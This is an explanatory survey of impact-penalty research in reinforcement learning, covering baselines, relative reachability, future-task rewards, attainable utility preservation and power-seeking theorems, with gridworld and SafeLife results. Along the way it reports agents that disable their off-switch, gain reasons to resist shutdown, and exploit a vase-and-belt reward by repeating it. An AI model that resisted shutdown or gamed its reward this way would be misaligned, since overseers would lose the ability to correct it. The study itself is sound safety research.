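An agent with the inaction baseline closes the door but destroys the vase it was sent to save, while one with the stepwise baseline saves that vase but leaves the door open. Under the stepwise baseline, closing the door would add a second penalty to the one for opening it, because the vase inside would break if the agent did nothing. Lindner and colleagues explain the difference between the two cases by the role each effect plays in the task, which neither baseline takes into account. The rescued vase is a consequence of completing the task, and often the reason for doing it, whereas the open door is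 only a means of getting to the shop.

The door problem arises partly because the rollout leaves the agent standing outside, doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead, while keeping inaction for the baseline rollout. An agent that was going to close the door would then incur no penalty for opening it. But it would still incur a penalty of 0.1 for closing it, so its total would be 0.85, compared with 0.9 for leaving the door open. The change would also weaken the protection of the rescued vase. An agent that planned to put the vase back would incur no penalty for rescuing it and 0.1 for putting it back, so the good and bad plans would tie at 0.9.

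By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues favoured the inaction baseline over the stepwise one they had used before. To prevent harmful offsetting, they change the task reward so that it covers every state in which the task is done, instead of only the moment of completion. They argue that a designer can reasonably be expected to say which effects belong to the task, though not to list everything an agent should avoid. If the agent earns 1 for every step the vase is off the belt, leaving it safe for 20 steps totals 20 − 2 = 18 after the impact penalty. Putting it back after one step still totals 0.9, so the agent leaves the vase off the belt.

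Lindner and colleagues find three drawbacks in this remedy. The first is that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage. Suppose the agent could save the vase only by smashing a second one, which would add 0.1 to the penalty on each of the 20 steps. It would still finish with 16 points, so it would smash the second vase. A reward of 0.15 per step would avoid this, because the agent would finish with 1 point if it could save the vase without the extra damage and −1 if it could not. But to choose that reward, the designer would have to know roughly how large both penalties would be.

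Another drawback is that many tasks have no finished state. A robot sorting parcels, for example, may earn rewards throughout an episode. The last drawback is that an agent that keeps earning rewards after completing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off. In the example with 18 points, it would lose 17.1 of them if it were shut down after one step. This seems the most serious of the three drawbacks, because a change meant to make the agent safer would give it a motive to resist control, and a smaller reward would weaken that motive without removing it.

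Lindner and colleagues propose a baseline that uses a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent could offset anything except the effects of reaching its goal. The rescued vase is safe because the agent reached its goal, so the agent would have to leave it alone, but it could prevent the draught, which comes from opening the door. This approach requires a correct graph and a task with a definite goal state, and Lindner and colleagues left open how to extend it to other tasks.

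### When doing nothing is dangerous

Inaction is a sensible baseline for a cleaning robot, which does no harm by standing still, but a driving agent on a motorway will probably crash if it does nothing. The stepwise baseline compares the agent's action at every moment with what would happen if the driver had just let go of the controls. Steering safely round a bend then counts as a large impact, since it prevents a crash. Krakovna and colleagues noted the opposite error in 2018, where an agent on a winding road incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway. The inaction baseline can fail in the same way if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

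In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues argue that a baseline need not be safe. Its purpose is to represent what happens by default, so that the agent is not held responsible for outcomes it did not cause. This is a reasonable defence when the agent is a bystander, like the one in the sushi restaurant. It is much less convincing when people have given the agent a job in which doing nothing causes harm. A driver who lets go of the wheel, for example, is responsible for the crash that follows.

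Armstrong and Levinstein use a baseline world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the AI on. This seems to handle the motorway example better, because the human driver would still be driving. But they acknowledge that if an AI failed to start, its designers would probably try again, so a world without the AI might soon contain it.

A designer can also write a safe default by hand, such as following the road. Lindner and colleagues warn that this takes expert knowledge and time and is not always feasible. Krakovna and colleagues add that such a default is hard to define without referring to a particular task. In 2021 Lindner and colleagues considered this an open problem that researchers had to solve before using impact penalties for continuous control.

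### Surroundings where every action has a large effect

Both inaction baselines also work poorly in systems where small disturbances grow, such as the weather. If the deviation measure includes the weather, almost every action appears to have an enormous impact.

Suppose the penalty can be at most λ and every plan except standing still incurs the maximum. A careful plan earns 10 points before the penalty and a careless one earns 12. At λ = 5 the totals are 5 and 7, so the agent chooses the careless plan. At λ = 15 they are −5 and −3, so it stands still. No value of λ makes the agent choose the careful plan, because both plans lose the same amount. The sushi tests contained a small version of this effect. One deviation measure depended only on whether the agent could get back to the starting state, which was impossible whatever it did. The penalty was therefore always at its maximum, and the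 agent behaved as if there were no penalty.

Lindner and colleagues observe that whether the agent can work under the penalty depends on which actions set off the large changes. If only firing a weapon does, the penalty can forbid firing and still let the agent work, but not if ordinary movement sets them off. Limiting the agent's foresight so that it notices fewer of these changes would be a poor solution, because the agent needs foresight to avoid side effects.

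A better approach is to describe the world less finely, so that trivial differences, such as the positions of air molecules, disappear. However, a storm still appears in a coarse description. An advanced system might also change how it describes the world, and the designer would then lose control over the level of detail.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest comparing probabilities instead of particular outcomes. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice partly as a result, and Alice wins. They think this should count as a low impact, because many minor events could have swung the result. Suppose Alice's chance of winning was 50% beforehand. If the AI cannot predict how the voter will react, her chance stays at 50% whatever it serves, and the measured impact is zero. If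 the AI knows that apricots will win Alice the election and serves them, her chance rises to nearly 100%, and the AI is penalized for the change.

The approach separates accidents from deliberate influence only if the AI can't predict the accidents. It also conflicts with what Krakovna and colleagues want in the case of the visitor who knocks over the vase on 10% of visits. An agent that always stopped the visitor, and then broke the vase itself one time in ten, would leave the probabilities unchanged. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working impact penalty based on probabilities.

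### Inaction as a standard for judging outcomes

The theoretical paper *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a world without the agent for a different purpose, which is to distinguish a catastrophe from a merely disappointing result. It defines the baseline value, V₀, as how well things are expected to go, by the designer's preferences, if nobody deploys the agent. Anything below V₀ counts as harmful. But a robot that knocks over a vase falls below V₀ without causing a catastrophe, so defining catastrophe requires a second reference point.

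They call it the orthogonal value, V⊥. It is the expected value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. In the video game Minecraft, where players build cities out of blocks, it could be a world of randomly placed blocks. An outcome with value V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if:

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V₀

In the gridworld example, V₀ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is 0, so an agent is catastrophic to degree 0.5 if its expected value is 3.9 or less. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the good state people have already reached, and 3.7 from the improvements they are expected to make without the agent. This baseline therefore includes continuing human activity, like an inaction baseline and unlike a starting-state baseline.

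Marklund and colleagues use a baseline to evaluate performance, and they contrast this with research on side effects, which uses one to constrain behaviour. Under their approach, an agent that cures a disease scores above V₀ and has no reason to undo the cure. Chaotic weather also causes less difficulty, because a change counts only if people are better or worse off on average. Both advantages require comparing values instead of states, which in turn requires a reward function that captures what people want. A mathematical definition can refer to such a function even if nobody has written it down, but an agent could not then compute a penalty from it.

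## Relative reachability and future tasks: penalising lost options

A simple way to penalize lost options is to check whether the agent can still return to its starting state. Researchers had already used this check to keep robots from getting stuck while they learn. It works for the robot and the vase: the robot goes around the vase because no later action can repair a broken one.

The check fails when the task itself requires an irreversible action. *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of making an omelette. A strict rule against irreversible actions would forbid it, because a broken egg can't be put back together. A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, but a yes-or-no penalty reaches its maximum with the first broken egg. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2020 that the robot would get the same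 penalty for breaking an egg as for setting the kitchen on fire, so after the first egg the penalty gives it no reason to avoid further damage.

### From one state to all of them

Relative reachability replaces the single check with one for every state. The first step is to define how reachable a state s is from another state x:

C(x; s) = max E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to s, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and the maximum is over all the policies the agent could follow. The agent's current state has a reachability of 1, and a state it can never reach has a reachability of 0. At γ = 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.9² = 0.81.

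As γ approaches 1, the number of steps stops mattering, and C becomes undiscounted reachability, the highest probability with which the agent could ever reach s. In a deterministic environment, this is 1 for states the agent can reach and 0 for the rest.

The penalty then compares the agent's actual state, sₜ, with the baseline state, b:

d(sₜ, b) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(C(b; s) − C(sₜ; s), 0)

For each state s, the formula takes the drop in reachability compared with the baseline, then averages these drops over all |S| states. The 2018 paper originally used the sum, and the revised version uses the average.

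The "max" keeps gains from cancelling losses, so an agent cannot make up for destroying one option by creating another. Krakovna and colleagues object that empowerment, a related measure of how much control an agent has over its future, allows such offsetting. If the agent replaced the dish on a sushi belt with a vase, its empowerment might stay the same, so a penalty on lost empowerment would miss the destroyed sushi.

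Discounting determines whether the agent is penalised for damage it can repair. In a 2021 interview on the AI risk research podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked Krakovna about an agent that breaks a vase it could mend. Undiscounted reachability gives no penalty, because the intact-vase state is still reachable. With discounting, the penalty grows with the time the repair takes. If the repair takes ten steps, the reachability of the intact-vase state drops from 1 to 0.35 at γ = 0.9, but only to 0.90 at γ = 0.99.

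A lower γ therefore catches more repairable damage, but it also brings back the offsetting problem. After the agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, the baseline world, in which the vase is broken, is one step away instead of zero. In a small model in the 2018 paper, the agent loses λ(1 − γ) for this on every remaining step. With λ = 1 and 20 steps left, the loss is 2 points at γ = 0.9 and 0.2 points at γ = 0.99. If the extra movement needed to break the vase loses the agent 1 point, the agent breaks it at γ = 0.9 and leaves it alone at γ = 0.99.

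### What it means to count every state equally

If a robot can stand in two positions in a room with one vase, which is either whole or broken, there are four possible states. Breaking the vase makes the two states with a whole vase unreachable, so the undiscounted penalty is 2/4 = 0.5.

With two vases there are eight states. Breaking one vase makes four of them unreachable, for a penalty of 4/8 = 0.5. Breaking both leaves two reachable, for a penalty of 6/8 = 0.75. Relative reachability therefore gives the robot a reason to spare the second vase after breaking the first, which the yes-or-no check does not.

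But the second vase adds only half as much as the first. Breaking k vases gives a penalty of 1 − (1/2)ᵏ, however many vases there are, so the third adds 0.125 and the tenth about 0.001. Perversely, this can lead a robot that would spare a single vase to break all of them when there are many. Suppose λ is 1 and the robot loses 0.1 points of task reward for each vase it avoids. In a room with one vase, the robot goes round it, since the 0.1 points it loses are less than the 0.5 penalty for breaking it. In a room with twenty, it would lose 2 points by avoiding them all but just under 1 by breaking them all, and breaking them all is its best option.

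The flaw comes from treating each complete arrangement of the room as a separate option. Any given vase is whole in half of the possible arrangements of twenty vases, so the first breakage makes half of all arrangements unreachable. In the interview, Krakovna mentioned that one can also measure the reachability of sets of states. If "vase 7 is whole" counted as one option, each breakage would remove one option and add the same amount to the total penalty, but someone would have to decide which sets to count.

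Equal counting also makes the penalty depend on how many conditions an object can be in. Suppose a cardboard box can stand in any of ten places, and the robot pushes it into a corner where it is permanently stuck. Ignoring the robot's own position, nine of the ten options disappear, and the penalty is 0.9. Breaking a valuable vase, which has only two conditions, gives a penalty of 0.5. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people care about reaching some states much more than others, and they suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. That would correct the ranking of the box and the vase, but it would also put human values back into the measure.

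### The 2018 gridworld experiments

A gridworld called Box is the main test of whether a measure can distinguish degrees of irreversibility. A box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it is stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right, where it can still be moved. The agent earns 50 points at the goal and loses 1 for each move, so the short route earns 45 and the longer one 43. A separate safety score, hidden from the agent, subtracts 10 points from this total if the box ends up in the corner, so the short route scores 35 and the longer one 43.

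Neither route lets the agent return to the starting state. After moving the box to the right, the agent can push it back, but then ends up on the wrong side of it. A useful measure must still score the corner route as worse.

Krakovna and colleagues compared undiscounted relative reachability with two simpler penalties. One measured the distance between the actual state and the baseline, using the positions of the agent and the object. The other depended on how easily the agent could return to the start. They also tested the measures on the two conveyor belts, one with the vase to be rescued and one with the sushi, where safe behaviour scores 50 and unsafe behaviour scores 0.

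| Measure | Baseline | Box | Vase on belt | Sushi on belt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Distance | Inaction | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Distance | Starting state | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Return to start | Starting state | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |

In Box, relative reachability produced the best safety score, 43, at every penalty weight from 0.05 to 2. The other measures failed at every weight. The return-to-start penalty reached its maximum once the box moved in either direction, so the agent took the short route. The distance penalty penalised moving the box down and moving it right equally. It would have rewarded the agent for putting the box back, but walking round to do so took four moves, enough to reach the goal instead.

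The failures on the belts were the interference and offsetting already described. When weighted heavily, the distance penalty with the inaction baseline also kept the agent from rescuing the vase at all. The revised paper added the stepwise inaction baseline and further measures to the comparison.

These experiments test a concept. Krakovna and colleagues designed the measure to have certain properties, chose environments that illustrate them, and gave the penalties full knowledge of each environment. Krakovna said in the AXRP interview that she wanted to check the measure against her intuitions, which is easy in small worlds. She had also become less enthusiastic about the vase test. In its first version, the agent learned to keep putting the vase on the belt and taking it off, collecting the reward each time. The researchers prevented this by arranging the belt so that the agent could never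 catch up with a vase it had put back. The test therefore illustrates bad reward design as much as it illustrates impact penalties.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Relative reachability matched people's intuitions in the gridworlds, but its formula had no deeper justification. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues supplied one by arguing that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else later in the same surroundings. If the robot breaks the vase today, it cannot put flowers in it tomorrow, though this would not matter if nobody were ever going to use the room again.

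They therefore add a reward for being able to carry out possible future tasks:

r_aux(sₜ) = β · D(sₜ) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(sₜ)

Each future task i consists of reaching one goal state. F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and the paper makes all goal states equally likely. Vᵢ measures how well the agent could do task i from its present state. It equals the discounted reachability of the goal, E[γᴺ], where N is the number of steps to the goal on the best route. β weights future tasks relative to the current one. The factor D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, because the paper interprets γ as the probability that the current task continues for another step.

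In the room with two positions and one vase, suppose moving and breaking the vase each take one step, and γ = 0.9. If the robot finishes on the left with the vase whole, the four goal states are 0, 1, 1 and 2 steps away, so their values are 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.81, which average 0.90. If it finishes there with the vase broken, the values are 1, 0.9, 0 and 0, which average 0.48. At β = 1, breaking the vase therefore lowers the reward at the end by about 0.43, so a detour is worth taking if it lowers the reward by less than that.

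On its own, this reward encourages interference, as a starting-state baseline does. Krakovna and colleagues analyse a two-state case in which the world moves irreversibly from the first state to the second unless the agent prevents it. The agent interferes whenever F(first) > (1 − γ) · F(second). At γ = 0.99, it keeps the world in the first state unless tasks there are less than a hundredth as likely as tasks in the second.

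To remove this incentive, they introduce an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. Both agents then hypothetically attempt the future task, and the real agent earns the reward only when both have reached the goal. If it arrives first, it has to wait. With N steps for the agent and N′ for the reference agent, the value of the task becomes:

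Vᵢ = E[γ^max(N, N′)]

In the reference agent's version of the sushi restaurant, the customer has eaten the dish, so the reference agent can never complete a task involving it. N′ is therefore infinite and the value is 0 whatever the real agent does, so the real agent gains nothing by taking the sushi. But if a vase would have survived, the reference agent can still use it, so the real agent loses reward by breaking it.

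If actions have predictable results, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability. The value for a task is then the smaller of γᴺ and γᴺ′, which equals γᴺ′ − max(γᴺ′ − γᴺ, 0). The agent cannot affect the first term, since it depends only on the reference agent. The second is the relative reachability penalty for that goal state. Krakovna said she found it reassuring that a different starting point had led to almost the same measure. The agreement supports the idea that lost options are worth measuring, but it isn't independent evidence that the penalty works in practice.

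### How well the future-task reward worked

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method on sushi, vase and box gridworlds and on two Soko-coin puzzles. In the puzzles, the agent collects two or three coins with the same number of boxes in the way, and it can reach the coins faster by pushing the boxes where they can't be retrieved. Collected coins disappear, so the task always involves irreversible changes.

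They used an exact version of the method and an approximate one, in which a small neural network estimates how easily the agent could get from any state to any goal. For each agent, they chose the highest β that still let it do its task. The approximate agents had to earn at least 90% of the full task reward. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode.

| Added reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
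|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future tasks, approximate, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, approximate, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Agents using the exact method with a baseline behaved perfectly in every environment where the method could run. The return-to-start reward did no better than no added reward in the three environments where the task required an irreversible change. Agents with this reward left the sushi alone only because returning to the start was impossible in this version of the restaurant.

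The approximate method is more informative because anything larger than a gridworld would need it. It prevented 88% of side effects in Vase, 78% in Box, about 74% with two boxes and coins, and about 65% with three. The method was less reliable in the harder puzzles, which were still tiny, though four environments are too few to establish a trend.

### Cost, description and harm that can be undone

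The exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of objects, and relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states. Twenty objects with two possible conditions each have about a million arrangements, and so about a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues suggested calculating the penalty over a limited set of representative states, but the result would then depend on which states the designer or the agent chose.

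A finer description of the world makes matters worse, because two states that look the same to a person can count as different. The 2018 paper includes a version that gives partial credit for reaching a similar state. If δ is the distance between two states, reaching one instead of the other earns a credit of e^(−δ). A replacement vase in a slightly different shade, at a distance of 0.1, would earn 0.90, while a heap of fragments at a distance of 3 would earn 0.05. This version doesn't require returning to exactly the same state, but someone has to supply the distances, which determine which losses matter.

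In 2021, Krakovna thought the description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference people care about. If someone prefers green vases to red ones, for example, it has to include colour. She hoped that a household robot would learn suitable features while doing its work, and that designers could then define the penalty over those features. She had not tried to build this. Like Lindner and colleagues, she doubted that an impact measure could be both useful and free of human values.

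A more basic difficulty is that relative reachability penalizes reversible harm little or not at all. In the 2018 sushi test, the agent with undiscounted relative reachability sometimes pushed the dish off the belt by accident. Because it could put the dish back at any time, it had no incentive to do so, and the customer went without. Discounting would penalize the agent for the time needed to restore the dish, but not for the customer's hunger in the meantime. A robot that locked someone in a room and kept the key could let them out in a step or two, so its penalty would be small.

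Both methods also measure what the agent can do, which may differ from what people can do. *Be Considerate* (2021) points this out about the future-task reward.

Suppose a tall robot tidies a workshop by moving every tool to a shelf three metres up. It can still reach the tools in seconds, so it has lost almost nothing, but the people who work there can no longer reach them.

### Open problems and recent work on reversibility

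Krakovna expected the idea of lost options to remain part of any good impact measure, but she was much less confident about the baseline. In the AXRP interview, she was dissatisfied even with the baseline she had come to prefer, in which the agent does nothing from the start. Comparing the world with one in which the agent never acted becomes less relevant the longer the agent works. Designers could reset the baseline whenever the agent finishes part of its task, but she called this ad hoc and thought there might be no elegant answer.

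Filan pointed out that the formal test for interference requires doing nothing to be the best policy when there is no task, but does not determine how a measure should rank the other policies. That ranking matters once the agent has a task and doing nothing is no longer best. Krakovna agreed but had no solution. She also had no good definition of a butterfly effect, meaning a large consequence of a tiny action. If the penalty ignores such effects, an agent could use them to influence the world unnoticed, but if it includes them, it may create strange incentives. She leaned towards discouraging even beneficial butterfly effects, because people would not be able to understand why the agent was acting as it did.

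She wanted to see whether an agent that moves through a realistic room, and sees only part of it at a time, would still avoid the vases. Her main worry about her own research was that developers might rely on an impact measure that seemed to work and leave out more useful safeguards.

More recent work has returned to the narrower question of whether an agent can undo an action. *Learning to Undo* (2025) has the agent learn an estimate, Φ, of how reversible each action is in each state, and subtracts λ(1 − Φ) from its reward. The method also makes the agent turn back after a move that works out badly. The penalty needs no list of states and no baseline, so it takes much less computation than relative reachability. But it applies to each action regardless of how much damage the action does. Breaking two vases with two separate blows would incur a penalty of up to 2λ, while tipping over a cabinet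 with a hundred vases in it would incur at most λ.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested that method and several others on tasks where the agent must learn without being reset to the start. As the tasks became less reversible, agents using each of these methods got permanently trapped more often, while agents that got resets kept learning steadily. On versions of the tasks with the same geometry but no irreversible trap, no agents without resets got stuck, so the failures came from irreversibility rather than task difficulty.

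The methods tested did not include relative reachability, and the benchmark concerns accidents during learning more than flaws in the reward. Still, an agent that had to learn reachability from experience would have a similar problem. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that such an agent would not be penalised for cutting off states it did not yet know about, so it would still cause side effects during training.

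## Attainable utility preservation: penalising changes in what the agent could do

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces relative reachability's list of states with a list of goals. The agent still has only one task, but AUP penalises it for any change in how well it could pursue the other goals.

Turner and colleagues motivate the idea in *Conservative Agency* by treating reward design as a game with several rounds, in which the designer supplies a reward, the agent acts on it, and the designer corrects it. Little is lost if a factory robot goes to the wrong place in the first round, but if it breaks an expensive machine, correcting the reward will not undo the damage. The agent should therefore stay able to pursue the corrected reward, even though nobody yet knows what it will be.

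### From auxiliary rewards to a penalty

The method has five steps.

1. The designer chooses a set of auxiliary rewards, R₁ to Rₙ. Each one stands for a goal that the agent is not trying to achieve.
2. For each auxiliary reward, the agent learns a Q-value, Qᵢ(s, a), for every action in every state. This is the total discounted reward it could collect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best at that goal.
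3. The penalty for an action is the sum of the absolute differences between taking it and doing nothing (∅): Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.
4. The scale is the agent's total ability if it does nothing: Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).
5. The agent's new reward is the task reward minus the weighted ratio: R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

Suppose the auxiliary goals are stacking crates and watering plants. If the agent does nothing, their values are 10 and 4. If it drives over the garden hose to save time, they are 10 and 1. The penalty is 0 + 3 = 3 and the scale is 10 + 4 = 14, so the ratio is 0.214. With a task reward of 1 for driving over the hose, the immediate net reward is 1 − 4 × 0.214 = 0.143 at λ = 4 and −0.07 at λ = 5. Doing nothing scores 0, so if no later rewards depend on the choice, the agent drives over the hose at λ = 4 and does nothing at λ = 5.

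The penalty is divided by the scale because the units of a reward are arbitrary. If the designer multiplied both auxiliary rewards by ten, the penalty would rise to 30 and the scale to 140, leaving the ratio unchanged.

The agent can learn all the Q-values from the same experience. Whenever it moves from s to s′, it adjusts each Qᵢ(s, a) towards the auxiliary reward it has just received plus γ times the highest value available from s′. Turner and colleagues prove that these values and the AUP reward converge under standard conditions. They also show that relative reachability is a special case of AUP, with one auxiliary goal for every state and a penalty only for losses. In a world with 1,000 states, relative reachability needs a value for each of a million pairs of states, while AUP with thirty auxiliary goals and five actions needs 150,000 Q-values. With those goals and actions fixed, the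 number of Q-values grows in proportion to the number of states, while the number of pairs grows with its square.

### Why gains in ability count

Attainable utility preservation penalises an agent for gaining capability as well as losing it, because the designer has to remain able to correct the agent. Suppose people are about to switch an agent off, so its two auxiliary values are only 2 and 1 if it does nothing. If it disables the switch, they rise to 10 and 4. A penalty on losses alone would be zero. The absolute changes add up to 11, and dividing by the scale of 3 gives a ratio of 3.67, so at λ = 1 the agent would need a task reward above 3.67 to make disabling the switch worthwhile.

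*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts AUP to set λ while the agent runs. It gives a similar reason for using absolute changes, which is that they discourage an agent from manipulating or preserving particular capabilities.

The rule also penalises harmless gains in ability. A robot that fetches a ladder can reach more shelves and pursue many goals better than before, so it is penalised even if fetching the ladder is its job. The designer has to set λ low enough to permit this but high enough to discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch.

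### Power and catastrophe

An agent that avoids shutdown becomes better at almost everything, which is close to what people mean by gaining power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Andrew Critch is one of the co-authors. Their formula is:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the highest total discounted reward the agent could collect from state s under a reward function R, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average reward. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either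 has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two random numbers. One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power.

With enough random auxiliary rewards, AUP limits changes in power almost by definition. The average of a set of absolute changes is never smaller than the absolute value of their average, and the average change in attainable reward is proportional to the change in power. An action that greatly increases the agent's power must therefore incur a large penalty. But an action can also be penalised without changing the agent's average ability. If it raises one auxiliary value by 3 and lowers another by 3, the penalty is 6 although the average change is zero.

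Turner and his co-authors also prove that many environments favour power-seeking. For example, suppose an agent will end up permanently in one of three rooms, one behind a left-hand door and two behind a right-hand door. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to the rooms, and in four of them the best room is on the right. The general proof also works by swapping rewards between outcomes. If one choice leads to a copy of every outcome the other offers, plus others, most reward functions favour that choice. When one choice is shutdown and the other leaves many outcomes open, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

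These are theorems about optimal policies in environments with particular symmetries. Turner's "catastrophic convergence conjecture", which has not been proved, goes further. It proposes that when agents with goals unlike ours cause catastrophes, they tend to do so because gaining power serves those goals. If this is right, an agent with no incentive to gain power would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe, even if its goal were wrong.

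In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes how much the theorems show about real danger. He argues that keeping options open and avoiding shutdown fall far short of taking permanent control over humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he notes, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. He also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the designers. Counting all possible reward functions doesn't show which ones people will choose, and choosing well may or may not be difficult.

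These objections weaken the case that power-seeking is likely, and therefore the conjecture. They weaken the link between AUP and power much less, because AUP's auxiliary rewards can actually be random, whatever task the designer chooses. A more direct problem for AUP is that an agent can cause harm without gaining or losing power. For example, a system running a chemical plant could poison a river and remain just as able to pursue its auxiliary goals.

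Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), brought together AUP and the power theorems and extended the theorems to many kinds of suboptimal decision-making. He wrote that he had a way to reduce an agent's impact but no way to reliably prevent it from seeking power. He also thought that, unless the field changed course, there was about a 70% chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years.

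### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid: wedging a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. The agent earned 1 point for its task, and a hidden score subtracted 2 points for the side effect. For each trial, the researchers drew 30 auxiliary rewards at random, each assigning every state a number between 0 and 1. The agent learned for 6,000 episodes, exploring at random in the first 4,000.

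They then changed one part of the design at a time.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, planning with rollouts | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, comparing one step only | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, penalising losses only | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
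| AUP, starting-state baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Relative reachability | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The off-switch column supports penalising gains, since the agent penalised only for losses disabled the switch. But the table does not show that goals are a better basis for a penalty than states, because relative reachability used a different baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tests with AUP's stepwise baseline and absolute changes. The planning agents also had perfect models of their worlds.

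The formula limits how large λ can be in these tests. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal and all its auxiliary values fall to zero. The penalty then equals the scale, so the net reward for finishing is 1 − λ. This is 0.33 at the default λ of 0.67, but if λ is above 1, the reward is negative and the agent never finishes.

### Why random goals can work at all

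A random auxiliary reward contains no information about vases, crates or people, but Turner and colleagues explain that it is still useful because losing the ability to do one thing often means losing the ability to do others. For example, a person who goes hiking will take longer to reach the airport and almost anywhere else in town. If abilities at different goals were unrelated, the designer would need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects", but five were enough in the crate test.

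A simple case shows why a few random rewards can be enough. Suppose an agent can reach 20 states and stay in whichever has the highest reward. Breaking a vase cuts off the 10 states in which the vase is whole. A random reward is equally likely to be highest in any of the 20 states, so there is a 1/2 chance that its best state is lost. The chance that five random rewards all keep their best state is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. If an action cut off only one state, that chance would be about 77%. A few random rewards will therefore usually detect an action that removes a large share of the agent's options, but they will often miss narrower losses that people might care about just as much.

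Another problem is that the penalty becomes tiny in large worlds. With 20 states, the expected value of the best reward is 20/21, or 0.952, and losing half the states lowers it to 0.909. With a million states, losing half lowers it by only about a millionth, because a nearly perfect alternative almost always remains. Discounting would restore some of the difference if the alternatives were far away. The agent would also struggle to learn a separate random number for each state. For larger worlds, researchers needed auxiliary rewards with more structure.

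### SafeLife

In Conway's Game of Life, each cell on a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, turned it into a game for testing side effects. They thought AUP and relative reachability needed more research before anyone could use them in worlds that large and changeable.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks, which have billions of possible states instead of dozens. The agent moves through a grid, creating and destroying cells, and sees a window of 25 × 25 squares. It earns reward for building grey patterns in marked places or removing red ones. Green patterns have no effect on its reward, and it can disturb moving patterns just by walking near them. The side-effect score measures how much the arrangement of green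 cells at the end of an episode differs from what it would have been without the agent. Disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4 to the score.

The researchers used a single auxiliary reward, which they obtained in three stages.

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each view of the game into one number.
2. That number became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could raise the number from different situations.
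3. The agent trained on its real task for 3.9 million steps with the AUP penalty, while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

Nobody chose what the number should represent. The formula was also simpler than in the gridworlds. It averaged over auxiliary rewards and did not divide by a scale.

The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm, PPO, trained without a penalty.

| Task | Task reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP, as a share of those without |
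|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new yellow cells appear at random | 111% of the reward without a penalty | 39% |
| Remove red patterns | About the same | About 75% |

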